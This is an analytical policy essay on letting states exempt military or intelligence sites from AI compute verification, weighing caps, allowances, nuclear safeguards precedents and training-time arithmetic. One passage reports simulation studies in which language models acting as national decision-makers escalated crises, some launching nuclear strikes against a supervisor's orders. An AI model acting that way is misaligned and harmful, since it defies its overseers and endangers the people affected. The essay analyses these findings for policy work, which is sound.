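# Exempting military and other sensitive sites from AI compute verification, and tightening the exemptions over time

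## What an exemption from verification is

Compute verification means checking how a state uses its AI chips, so that other states can tell whether it is keeping an agreement on AI. Governments might agree to train no model above a certain size, or to release none before it has passed certain tests. Under an exemption, a state names a site or computing job that it does not want a rival to examine, most likely a military or intelligence one, and the rival accepts that some or all of the usual checks will not apply to it. No agreement verified this way exists yet, and few people have written about how exemptions would work.

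### How compute verification would work

Most schemes focus on chips because chips are physical. Large-scale AI work needs specialised processors that someone has to buy, house and power, whereas data and algorithms can cross a border in a file. This section uses the terms Prover and Verifier from Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The Prover is the state that has to show it is keeping the agreement, together with the firms on its territory. The Verifier is the rival state or international body that examines the evidence. In a treaty between the United States and China, each country would be both.

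A workload is one job run on AI chips, such as training a model or answering users' requests. The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Because chips differ in speed, they are counted in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, which at its peak performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the number format common in training. A chip twice as fast counts as two. The size of a training run is the number of H100-equivalents multiplied by that peak speed, by the share of it they actually reach, and by the number of seconds they run. For example, ten thousand H100-equivalents working at 40% of peak for 100 days perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

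Verification starts with a declaration, in which the Prover lists its sites, its chips and what it uses them for. The Verifier then only has to find a discrepancy, as Harack and colleagues point out. Without a declaration, it would have to learn nearly everything about the Prover's computing to conclude that nothing forbidden was going on.

The next checks test whether the declared uses are as stated. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides them into two kinds. The first tests whether the Prover's models and their outputs came from the declared process, and the second tests whether the declared models, data and code have the properties the agreement demands, such as an acceptable result on a safety test. Suppose a firm declares the training run above. Physically secured chips that the Verifier trusts could repeat part of the run and compare the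 results, and power meters in the data centre could give a rough estimate of how much computing had taken place. If the meters indicated twice the declared 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the firm would have to explain the difference.

The remaining task is to find undeclared compute, meaning chips that the Prover has hidden in breach of the agreement. The Verifier tries to account for all the capacity inside known data centres, and also looks for secret data centres and for large numbers of chips scattered across smaller sites. Baker and colleagues would rely here partly on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and each side's intelligence agencies, with satellite images as a supplement.

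### The Oxford proposal

Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that future treaties may have to govern even that work. Information that proves compliance can also make a state less secure, so much of their report is about ways to check computing without exposing it. One option they mention would let a military prove compliance without revealing anything else to the Verifier, including where the chips are. They discuss exemptions only in an appendix on good practice, as one of several ways to phase in an agreement. States negotiating such agreements particularly fear sharp shifts of power against them, and a gradual start is meant to ease that fear.

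A state could ask to exempt a small number of AI workloads or sites from some kinds of scrutiny, at least at first. It could claim only a certain number of these exemptions. Others may learn something from how often states claim exemptions and how large the exempt workloads or sites are, such as what share of a country's compute goes to military AI. The limits on exemptions could also gradually tighten over time.

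The report runs to well over 150 pages but gives this possibility only four sentences, two of which begin with "Perhaps", and leaves it for others to develop. The same appendix describes the design of reassuring phases as a problem that the report does not grapple with. The report gives no figure for the cap and no timetable, and it doesn't say what happens when a state asks for an exemption that the other side takes for a pretext.

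Exemptions come at the state's request, so the Prover chooses what to shield. The phrase "some kinds of scrutiny" leaves room for partial exemptions. For example, inspectors might count the chips in a building without learning what the chips run. The cap applies to the number of exemptions, which on its own restrains a state very little. A hypothetical state with 1,000,000 H100-equivalents that may exempt three sites of any size could move most of its chips into three enormous data centres. An allowance, the limit on what a state may exempt, therefore has to cover the amount of compute as well. With an allowance of 5%, this state could shield 50,000 H100-equivalents, and the other 950,000 would remain under full checks. Running at the same speed and for the same 100 days as the training run above, the shielded chips could still perform about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five times as much as that run.

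"Tightening" means shrinking the allowance, which increases scrutiny. If the invented state's allowance fell from 5% to 4% and its total stayed the same, another 10,000 H100-equivalents would become subject to the ordinary checks. Scrutiny could also grow with the allowance unchanged, if the Verifier gained the right to check more things at exempt sites. Under this proposal, secrecy is greatest on the first day, and a state can't earn more of it through good behaviour.

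### Other ways of leaving chips unexamined

The Verifier cannot see what exempt or undeclared chips are doing, but exempt chips appear in the declaration. If the invented state uses only 30,000 of its 50,000-chip allowance and keeps another 20,000 chips in an unlisted warehouse, those 20,000 are a violation, even though they would have fitted inside the allowance. The Oxford passage does not state this, but a cap makes little sense otherwise, because the Verifier can only tell whether the state is within the cap if it knows about every chip that counts towards it.

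Some compute is not checked because it is too small to matter. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to uses of thousands of high-end chips over several months, which would leave out a typical university laboratory. A size threshold like this applies to everyone automatically, whereas an exemption is for compute large enough that the checks would otherwise apply. Harack and colleagues assume, pessimistically, that developers will be able to train large models across many separate data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, the threshold would have to be lower so that verification covers small sites too. That would bring more military computing under the agreement, and states would presumably want to exempt more of it.

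With delayed disclosure, the Verifier gets the information later, whereas an exemption carries no guarantee that it ever will. A state could fix a description of its sensitive sites with a cryptographic commitment, a short code that doesn't reveal the description but makes any later change to it detectable. The state would then disclose the description after an agreed time. Harack and colleagues discuss this approach alongside exemptions. It can be tightened by shortening the delay until disclosure is immediate. A designer could combine the two, for example by exempting a workload for two years and then requiring its records, but that would not help a state whose secret stays valuable for decades.

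Finally, some laws leave out military AI altogether. Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems to the extent that their purpose is exclusively military, defence or national security, whoever carries out the activity. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a human rights treaty that opened for signature in 2024, excludes matters of national defence and does not require its parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. These carve-outs remove the rules themselves, whereas an exemption from verification removes checks and can leave the rules in force. If an agreement bans training runs above some size, the ban can still bind an exempt military site, but the other side has fewer ways to detect a breach. The carve-outs also have no cap, no duty to declare what falls under them, and no date by which they narrow.

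### Where negotiations stand in December 2026

The United States and China are talking about AI, but nothing in the public accounts suggests that this includes verifying compute. In September the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next round.

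*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes a speech by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side. Bessent said the two countries aimed to set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents, and he expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. Analysts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought that incident warnings were a realistic goal and that comprehensive governance was not on the agenda. One of them, the consultant Paul Triolo, said the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. Exemptions from verification address the same problem on a much larger scale.

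Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. In the Chinese state account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for AI to remain under human control, without mentioning the military. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported a promise of more cooperation on AI and no major breakthrough.

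Even a written version would do little for compute verification. It would be a promise about how commanders make decisions, and counting chips in a data centre cannot show whether a person approved a strike. Harack and colleagues treat these problems separately for similar reasons. They think states could verify rules on data-centre computing after five years of serious effort, but they expect only limited success with AI-enabled weapons in that time. Exempting sites is part of the data-centre problem, and neither government has publicly offered to open any data centre, military or civilian, to the other. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported. He and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

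The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September is a different kind of instrument, because none of its main points, as summarized by the commentator thezvi, gives a foreign government a way to check anything. *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety* lists those points as voluntary commitments, robust internal control, and layers of internal and external review.

Outside government, much of the argument has been about Plan A, the course of action recommended in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which decisive American and Chinese action delays superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* summarises the plan's requirements for the chip industry. Factories, buyers and data centres would register and submit to inspection, and the chips would eventually carry software that lets either government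 shut them down. At a military data centre, that software would go well beyond inspection, because a rival could switch the site off. Anyone drafting an exemption would have to say whether it covers the shutdown software as well as inspection. Friedman's critique of the plan, *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, lists "who inspects military-linked infrastructure" among the disputes over relative power that a shared fear of AI does not settle.

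The tools are not ready either. Baker and colleagues judged in 2025 that checks built into chips or attached to them could be circumvented until research made substantial progress, though whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the AI company Anthropic described FlashProve, a system for proving that a particular model produced a particular output, and suggested that such proofs could help check compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. FlashProve addresses one part of checking declared uses but does not help find hidden chips. Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that the United States speed up work on verification technology.

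*Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey by David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is not an expert, reports that the technical tools were still not ready to deploy as of 1 December. He expects that if states signed a treaty to pause training today, it would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, with the new tools later allowing the data centres to restart. An exemption would be worth more under a shutdown, because an exempt site might be one of the few still running. Its owner would gain a far larger advantage from 50,000 working H100-equivalents than under a treaty that let everyone compute and checked what they did.

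## Whether to allow exemptions, and what to exempt

The chips a state most wants to exempt may be the ones its rival worries about. The best-developed argument for leaving some of them unexamined comes from a political science paper that isn't about AI. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Coe and Vaynman asked why states so seldom agree to limit their weapons when an arms race costs both sides so much.

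Coe and Vaynman think fear of secret cheating can't fully explain why states don't agree to arms control, though it is a common explanation. A state can always prove that it is complying, they argue, by letting inspectors go everywhere. They think states refuse because inspectors would also learn things unrelated to the treaty, such as how well a base is defended, that a rival could use in a war. Harack and colleagues call this transparency-security tradeoff the central political challenge for some of the AI agreements they examine.

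### When no level of inspection works

Coe and Vaynman build a model in which one state may secretly arm while another watches it. An appendix shows that the main results still hold when both can arm. The state that may arm corresponds to the Prover and the state watching it to the Verifier, and arming can represent a forbidden training run.

In each period the Prover can pay a cost k to try to arm, and it succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt has not yet succeeded, the Verifier notices it with probability τ. Letting inspectors in raises τ. The Prover will keep the agreement only if

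δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here δ is the weight both states give the next period relative to this one. G is how much better off the Prover would be newly armed than caught and punished. S is how much better off the two states are in total under the deal than if it collapses, which is the most the Verifier can offer as a reward for compliance. The right-hand side is the expected gain from cheating. The left-hand side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it. The Prover loses the reward if it succeeds, because the model assumes everyone then finds out, or if the Verifier catches it trying.

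Take the invented values δ = 0.9, S = 2, G = 5 and k = 0.1. If a cheating Prover has a 10% chance of success per period, a detection rate of about 10% deters it. If that chance doubles to 20%, the Verifier needs a detection rate of about 31%. The Verifier needs to monitor more closely when cheating would work faster or shift the balance of power further.

The required rate never reaches 100%, because a Prover that is better off inside the deal has something to lose. An agreement can therefore survive with some things unseen, which makes exemptions conceivable.

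Openness also has an upper limit. Inspections improve the Verifier's prospects in a war or an arms race. If the Verifier learns enough, it would do better to use that knowledge than to keep the deal, and the Prover, expecting this, would do better to expel the inspectors and arm. A deal that relies on inspections therefore needs a detection rate high enough to deter cheating but low enough to be safe, and such a rate may not exist. A deal can avoid this problem if satellites and spies can detect enough without inspections.

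Coe and Vaynman don't model exemptions, but it's fairly clear where one would fit in their model. Suppose it takes a 60% chance of detection to deter the invented state with 1,000,000 H100-equivalents from a forbidden training run. Suppose also that the state can't safely allow a chance above 40% if all its military and civilian data centres are open to inspection, so no deal is possible. Exempting the 5% of its compute located beside the most dangerous secrets might raise that limit to 80%. Inspectors could still reach 70% because most of the chips would remain open to them, so any rate between 60% and 70% would work. If the state exempted half its compute instead, inspectors might reach only 45%, which is too low to deter a forbidden run.

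Nobody has estimated these figures for AI. The model therefore supports allowing some exemptions without telling a negotiator whether 5% is too many.

### What the historical cases support

The closest precedent for an exemption is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States asked for inspections of almost any missile-related facility at any time, and the Soviets refused. American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept their own proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into plants where the United States was protecting stealth and radar secrets.

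In the second round, the Americans asked for intrusive inspections at only one production facility. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Negotiators understood that the Soviet Union could hide some violations under this arrangement, but they judged it good enough, and the treaty went through.

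Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about inspections. They concluded that their military objected more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power. A government deciding which AI sites to exempt will hear similar objections from its own agencies, and some will presumably be meant to avoid embarrassment.

Iraq is a harder case for anyone who favours exemptions. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. Almost all the obstructed visits involved presidential palaces, where Saddam Hussein lived, or the Special Security Office, which both guarded him and was charged with concealing the weapons programmes. American intelligence had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam therefore had reason to fear the inspections, but American officials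 mostly read the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

Exempting the palaces would have met Saddam's concern, but Washington could hardly have agreed, because the palaces were large and numerous enough to hide serious weapons work. They held the state's secrets and were also the best place to cheat. An exemption is easiest to grant when those are different places.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They failed to limit aircraft, partly because a factory could switch from civil to military planes. AI chips pose the same difficulty. Britain resisted inspections because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and it didn't want France to discover that the British guarantee against German attack was worth little. A state might similarly want to keep inspectors out of a military data centre to hide how little it contains.

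Coe and Vaynman also apply their theory to the Iran nuclear deal. They describe close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but none at the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. (Inspectors could request access to undeclared sites, including these bases.) Coe and Vaynman defend the omission because visits to the bases could have given the United States targeting information, and perfect transparency might have made the deal too dangerous for Iran to sign.

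They calculate that the arms races in their three main studies account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. The evidence is broad, but it relies heavily on how officials described the tradeoff at the time, and an official who disliked a treaty for other reasons could cite secrecy instead.

A prior question is whether governments want an agreement at all. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must first be seriously open to a deal, and saw little sign that they were. Vaynman's later book puts more weight on domestic politics. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, she argues that the uncertainty created by a change of leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible. If so, exemptions mainly help governments that have already decided they want an agreement.

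### The case against

Military systems may be the most important systems for an AI agreement to cover. If two states sign because each fears the other's use of AI for cyberattacks or war planning, a military exemption leaves out most of what they wanted to control.

Harack and colleagues assume that treaties may one day have to govern even secret military work. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic and isn't a forecast. But if it is right, an exemption can only last until engineers have built checks that a military can tolerate.

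Accidents are a separate worry, because a model trained by an army would be no easier to control than one trained by a company. Suppose the agreement bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP because nobody can reliably control the resulting models. At 40% of peak speed, the invented state's 50,000 exempt H100-equivalents could reach that limit in 58 days. Secrecy would also leave fewer outsiders able to notice a problem.

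Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, expect military AI to share the weaknesses of AI in general. They cite experiments by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models acted as national decision-makers in simulated crises. All five escalated, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. A later study of twelve newer models found similar behaviour, including nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's orders. These models are now well out of date, and simulations differ greatly from real military command, so it's hard to know how far the results apply in practice.

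Their point about the aftermath of an accident depends less on particular models. If a military AI system did something that another country took for an attack, the system's owner might be unable to explain the failure or guarantee that it wouldn't happen again. States normally calm such incidents by giving each other convincing explanations.

Opening military data centres to inspection would only partly help prevent accidents. Fujimoto and Benz write that there is currently no method for verifying whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. An inspector who knew about every training run at a base still wouldn't know how the model would act in a crisis. Compute checks are much better at showing how large a run was. For accident risk, then, an exemption's size seems to matter most. The risk is also a reason to keep the agreement's safety rules binding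 at exempt sites.

Fujimoto and Benz then propose the reverse of a military exemption, in which compute monitoring would apply to military AI but not civilian AI. They think this would be easier to accept, because monitoring general-purpose AI raises objections about innovation, privacy, competitiveness and the distribution of power. They also hypothesize that the amount of compute predicts specific risks better in military applications than in AI generally, and call for research to test this.

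The proposal would send inspectors to the places where, according to Coe and Vaynman, inspections would most harm the host's security. It would also require separating military AI from civilian AI, which Fujimoto and Benz themselves list among the obstacles to verification. If inspectors monitored only military chips, the hypothetical state could train a model on its other 950,000 H100-equivalents and then give it to the army.

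Military status is also a poor basis for deciding what to exempt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes gathering AI chips into declared, monitored facilities, but notes that other agreements might prefer to treat AI data centres as military facilities because of the threat they could pose. If a state classified all its data centres that way, an exemption for military sites would cover all of them. It is safer to exempt named sites and jobs, up to a fixed amount of compute.

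Whether to allow exemptions depends on the agreement's purpose. If the aim is to stop very large training runs anywhere in the world, a small military exemption does little harm, provided the exempt chips couldn't carry out such a run in any reasonable time. If the aim is to restrain military AI, the same exemption may defeat that aim.

### Sites, workloads and single checks

The broadest option is to exempt a whole site. Suppose the invented state names an intelligence agency's data centre and declares 20,000 H100-equivalents there. Inspectors never enter, which protects almost everything inside, including the building's defences, staff, network and the models it runs. But the Verifier then has to rely on the state's declaration for the number of chips. If the building holds 60,000, the state has exceeded its entire allowance of 50,000 and nobody outside knows. The Prover picks the site,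 and the Verifier can influence that choice only in ways the agreement provides in advance, such as a cap or a right to object.

A workload exemption is much narrower. For example, a commercial data centre might have 100,000 H100-equivalents, of which 5,000 run a job for the air force. Inspectors count all the chips and apply the usual checks to the other 95,000. The air force keeps its model, code and data private. The Verifier can't tell whether the job is training a new model or using an old one, but it can calculate how large a training run it could be. At 40% of peak speed, 5,000 H100-equivalents perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days and would need about 19 months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

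That calculation holds only if the exempt job stays on the exempt chips, so inspectors need a way to confirm that it isn't using the others. The military also has to accept foreign inspectors in a building where it does secret work, which some agencies will refuse. The government would request the exemption, but the company running the data centre would have to know about it and keep the exempt chips separate from the rest.

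States could also base exemptions on the type of work a site does. Harack and colleagues describe a case in which both sides believe that developing AI shifts power between them and that using it does not. Hidden sites could then run finished models, while all major development happened in large data centres at known locations. If the agreement broke down, the development sites would be exposed to attack, but each state would probably keep some of its working military AI, so neither would gain as much by striking first. This rule can be hard to enforce because some training methods run a model many times to produce the examples it learns from, which makes development look like use.

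Finally, a state could keep its sites under the agreement but refuse one kind of check, most obviously on where its chips are. Harack and colleagues expect armies that see chips as part of their military power to resist showing a rival the location of every chip, since the information would help someone plan an airstrike or a cyberattack. The state might reveal how many chips it has and what rules they follow without revealing where they are, perhaps by sealing them in shipping containers that report on their contents, an idea they call highly speculative.

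An exemption that hides only a site's location withholds the least information about compliance, if the reporting equipment works. But the Verifier could not make surprise visits or look for extra chips nearby. Both sides would have to agree on this exemption before the chips go into service, because they need to inspect the hardware together before the Prover moves it to the secret site.

Based on this comparison, a designer of exemptions should first identify the secret that the state wants to protect. If the secret is a model or its data, exempting the workload is enough. If it is the chips' location, the state can withhold the location and still accept a count of the chips. Closing a whole site to inspectors makes sense only when their presence in the building would expose the secret.

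### Paragraph 14 and nuclear submarines

The nuclear non-proliferation system has a clause much like an exemption for military AI. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that they aren't diverting nuclear material into weapons. The treaty doesn't ban other military uses of that material, such as powering a submarine.

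VCDNP (2023), a research centre in Vienna, describes how the clause was written. The IAEA's Board of Governors set up Committee 22 to decide what the safeguards agreements should contain. The committee's starting document already included language on leaving non-peaceful activities outside safeguards, and the committee turned this into paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the model agreement published as IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972).

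Under Paragraph 14, a state that wants to use safeguarded material in a permitted military activity must follow a procedure but doesn't have to justify the activity.

Under clause (a), the state informs the Agency of the activity and gives two assurances. The first is that the use won't break any promise to keep this particular material for peaceful purposes, a promise suppliers often demand. The second is that the state won't make nuclear explosives from the material while safeguards are off. An AI version could bar a state from moving chips to an exempt site if it had bought them on condition of civilian use. It could also require the state to confirm that the limits on training still apply there.

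Clause (b) requires the state and the Agency to make an arrangement that suspends safeguards only while the material is in the military activity. The arrangement identifies the period or circumstances of the suspension "to the extent possible", and safeguards apply again once the material returns to peaceful use. The state keeps the Agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material, and of any exports. For AI, that would mean reporting the number and type of exempt chips and any transfers abroad.

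Under clause (c), each arrangement needs the Agency's agreement, which the Agency must give as promptly as possible. That agreement covers matters such as timing, procedure and reporting. The Agency doesn't approve the military activity and receives no classified information about it.

An AI agreement could borrow most of paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, which provides for notice, a limited period and a declared quantity without exposing secrets. But the paragraph doesn't cap the quantity of exempt material, and it gives inspectors no way to confirm the declared quantity while the material is outside safeguards. INFCIRC/153 caps some minor exemptions by weight, for example at one kilogram in total of plutonium and enriched uranium, but those caps don't apply to naval fuel.

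The return to safeguards also works less well for chips than for uranium. If a state diverts fuel into a weapon, less comes back than expected from the accounts. But a state can use a chip in a forbidden training run and return it intact, while the trained model stays at the exempt site or leaves as a copied file. An AI version of clause (b) would have to cover the models trained during the exemption as well as the chips, perhaps by requiring the usual tests before anyone uses those models outside the exempt site.

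Rauf (2025), in *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, calls the provision a loophole in safeguards that could let a state divert enriched uranium, and argues that the Agency loses its continuous knowledge of where the material is. He also objects to the precedent, and in November 2025 he named Japan and South Korea as countries that might follow Australia and Brazil. The United States approved South Korea's plans that same month. The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026) reported that by September 2026 Seoul had formally notified the Agency that it wanted to begin talks.

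More than fifty years after Committee 22 finished its work, no country has concluded an arrangement of this kind, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*. Australia and Brazil are still in talks with the Agency, which publishes annual reports on each. Australia is acquiring its submarines under AUKUS, its partnership with Britain and the United States. Brazil is developing its own, and its talks are based on a comparable article in a safeguards agreement it shares with Argentina.

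The Australian talks have also produced a dispute about who gets to decide. In FCDO's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), Britain accused China of political interference and defended the right of states to negotiate with the Agency directly and in confidence. It said that once Australia and the Agency's staff had agreed on an arrangement, it would go to the Board "for appropriate action", which leaves unclear whether the Board has to approve it.

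China raised a similar objection to the South Korean talks in November. VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* reported that the Chinese ambassador wanted the Board and all member states to decide how the Agency monitors the fuel, while the United States said the Agency already had the authority to negotiate. An AI agreement between the United States and China could run into this argument the first time either claimed an exemption. The agreement should therefore state who accepts a request, how long they have to do so, and what happens to the site while the two countries disagree.

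### When the state alone decides

As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, the United States has no treaty obligation to accept IAEA safeguards. It was the non-nuclear-weapon states that undertook to accept them on their peaceful nuclear activities, as the preamble to Britain's own safeguards agreement states (UK government, 2018). The United States offered to accept safeguards anyway, partly to reassure countries such as West Germany and Japan that inspections wouldn't put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage.

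The American offer, in force since 1980, covers nuclear material in all US facilities except those associated with activities of "direct national security significance". The United States lists the eligible facilities and may add or remove them at will. The Agency chooses which listed facilities to inspect, and in practice has chosen only a few. A later protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, has a similar national security exclusion.

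Paragraph 14 keeps material under safeguards until the state completes a procedure to remove it. The American offer leaves facilities with direct national security significance off the list from the start. The United States therefore doesn't have to report how much material such facilities hold or seek anyone's agreement to exclude them, and it can leave off any number of them.

The American exclusion does little harm in the nuclear case because everyone knows that the United States has nuclear weapons, so inspectors don't need to establish that it isn't making them. In an AI agreement between two rivals, the facilities that each left off its list would be among those the other most wanted to know about. If both countries insisted on an American-style exclusion, the agreement would in effect cover only civilian compute, and neither would learn how much the other had left out.

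A combination of the two seems more workable. The state would choose what to exempt, as in the American offer, and could keep its reasons secret. It would have to declare the quantity exempted, as in paragraph 14, and keep that quantity within a cap. Neither nuclear arrangement imposes such a cap on military activities.

### Data centres on military bases

Where a state builds its data centres affects how much it will want to exempt. Coe and Vaynman expect the tradeoff to be worse when what is being inspected is "colocated" with other secrets, as at a weapons factory or military base. Harack and colleagues therefore advise keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. They argue that an inspector learns little of military value from walking past racks of AI chips but can learn a great deal from walking past an advanced weapon.

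American policy has moved the other way. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on data centre permitting, directing the Defense Department to identify suitable sites on military installations and lease land there for large data centre projects. The same month, the Energy Department selected four of its own sites for AI data centres, including Savannah River and Oak Ridge, where the United States does nuclear weapons work. In October 2025, the Air Force offered companies about 3,100 acres on five bases, including Edwards in California, where it tests new aircraft such as the B-21 bomber.

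Suppose a company in the invented state builds a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents on a base like Edwards and uses it for ordinary commercial work. Nothing on the chips is secret, but foreign inspectors would have to cross a test range to reach them. If the state exempts the site to keep inspectors off the base, it exempts 10% of its compute, twice its allowance. If the other side agrees to raise the allowance to 10%, it lets a commercial data centre go uninspected because aircraft are tested nearby.

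Fujimoto and Benz describe partnerships between defence contractors and leading AI companies, which could also bring secret military work into data centres that would otherwise be easy to inspect. A workload exemption could handle this, because inspectors can already enter the building. It wouldn't help on the air base, where the problem is getting inspectors to the building.

A separate fence and entrance would solve part of the problem if the data centre is far enough from the base's sensitive areas. For existing sites without these, the two states might have to negotiate escorted routes or covered vehicles. They could also agree that a data centre built on a base after the agreement takes effect gets no exemption merely because of its surroundings, which would give each government a reason to build new data centres elsewhere.

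## Setting the number and size of exemptions

An allowance of 5% means little until someone works out what the exempt chips could do if their owner decided to cheat. The formula for the size of a training run, turned round, gives the time that a number of chips would need for a forbidden one:

time = training FLOP ÷ (chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

The peak speed is still 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, but utilisation, the share of that speed the chips reach, is now 50% instead of 40%. The higher utilisation shortens the time, which makes the estimates a little more cautious.

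Suppose the hypothetical state with 1,000,000 H100-equivalents divides its allowance among five sites of 10,000 each. We can compare allowances by how long they would take to complete a very large training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This was the largest training-compute estimate that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, had published as of September 2025, though developers may well have exceeded it since. One site performs 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, so it would need 10⁸ seconds, or about 3.2 years. All five together would need about 231 days.

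### Limits per site and limits on the total

The 3.2-year figure is reassuring only if the sites can't train a model together. Data centres that do this have to keep exchanging updates, and slow links between them waste some of the chips' time. But Baker and colleagues note that training across many smaller clusters is increasingly successful. Even if the five sites lost a quarter of their speed, the run would take about 309 days. A state could also get around a per-site limit by exempting more sites. Twenty sites would give it 200,000 exempt H100-equivalents, which at full speed could finish the run in 58 days.

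Only a limit on the total fixes how much computing the state can do without verification. The invented state's limits of five sites and 10,000 H100-equivalents per site already imply a total of 50,000, but a separate total would let the Verifier agree to twenty sites of 2,500, if the army preferred that, without allowing any more computing. The total should also include exempt workloads in commercial data centres. Otherwise an air force job on 5,000 H100-equivalents there would add to the 50,000.

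The other two limits are still useful. Every exempt building is a place where the state could install undeclared chips, so the Verifier will want few such buildings. A size limit makes it easier to notice an overfilled building. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study from the Existential Risk Observatory, puts the power draw of 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts. If a site of that declared size draws 30 megawatts, the state will need to explain the difference. And if the two sides find a way to cut exempt sites off from each other, the figure of 3.2 years applies again.

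None of these limits makes the run impossible. An agreement might last for decades, and a patient state could finish the run in that time even on one site. Its model would probably be out of date by then.

### Choosing the forbidden run first

Proposed agreements differ widely in what they forbid. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set numerical limits. The lowest limit would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and the highest would ban only those above 10²⁷, a thousand times more. The invented state's exempt sites look harmless under the higher limits but large enough to defeat an agreement that sets one of the lower ones.

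| Largest permitted run (FLOP) | Time for one exempt site (10,000) | Time for all five (50,000) | H100-equivalents that would take one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2.3 days | 11 hours | 63 |
| 10²⁵ | 23 days | 4.6 days | 630 |
| 10²⁶ | 231 days | 46 days | 6,300 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (yardstick) | 3.2 years | 231 days | 32,000 |
| 10²⁷ | 6.3 years | 1.3 years | 63,000 |

The last column is the most useful one for negotiation. The Verifier chooses the minimum time a forbidden run should take on exempt chips, and the formula gives the allowance. Suppose the agreement bans runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and the Verifier wants such a run to take at least five years. It can then accept about 1,300 exempt H100-equivalents, or 0.13% of the invented state's chips. With the 5% allowance, the run would take only 46 days.

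These times may be too long, because developers have begun to train models using 8-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, an H100 peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, twice the speed assumed in the table. A cautious designer would halve every figure in the table.

The lowest limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They want to halt progress towards superintelligence, and they chose a limit slightly below the compute used to train some near-leading models of 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring.

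The draft also sets a cluster size below which nobody monitors the chips. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents has to be in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so few private individuals would be affected. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, are linked by fast connections or work together on a job. A cluster with more memory than 16 H100s is also over the limit, even if its chips are slow.

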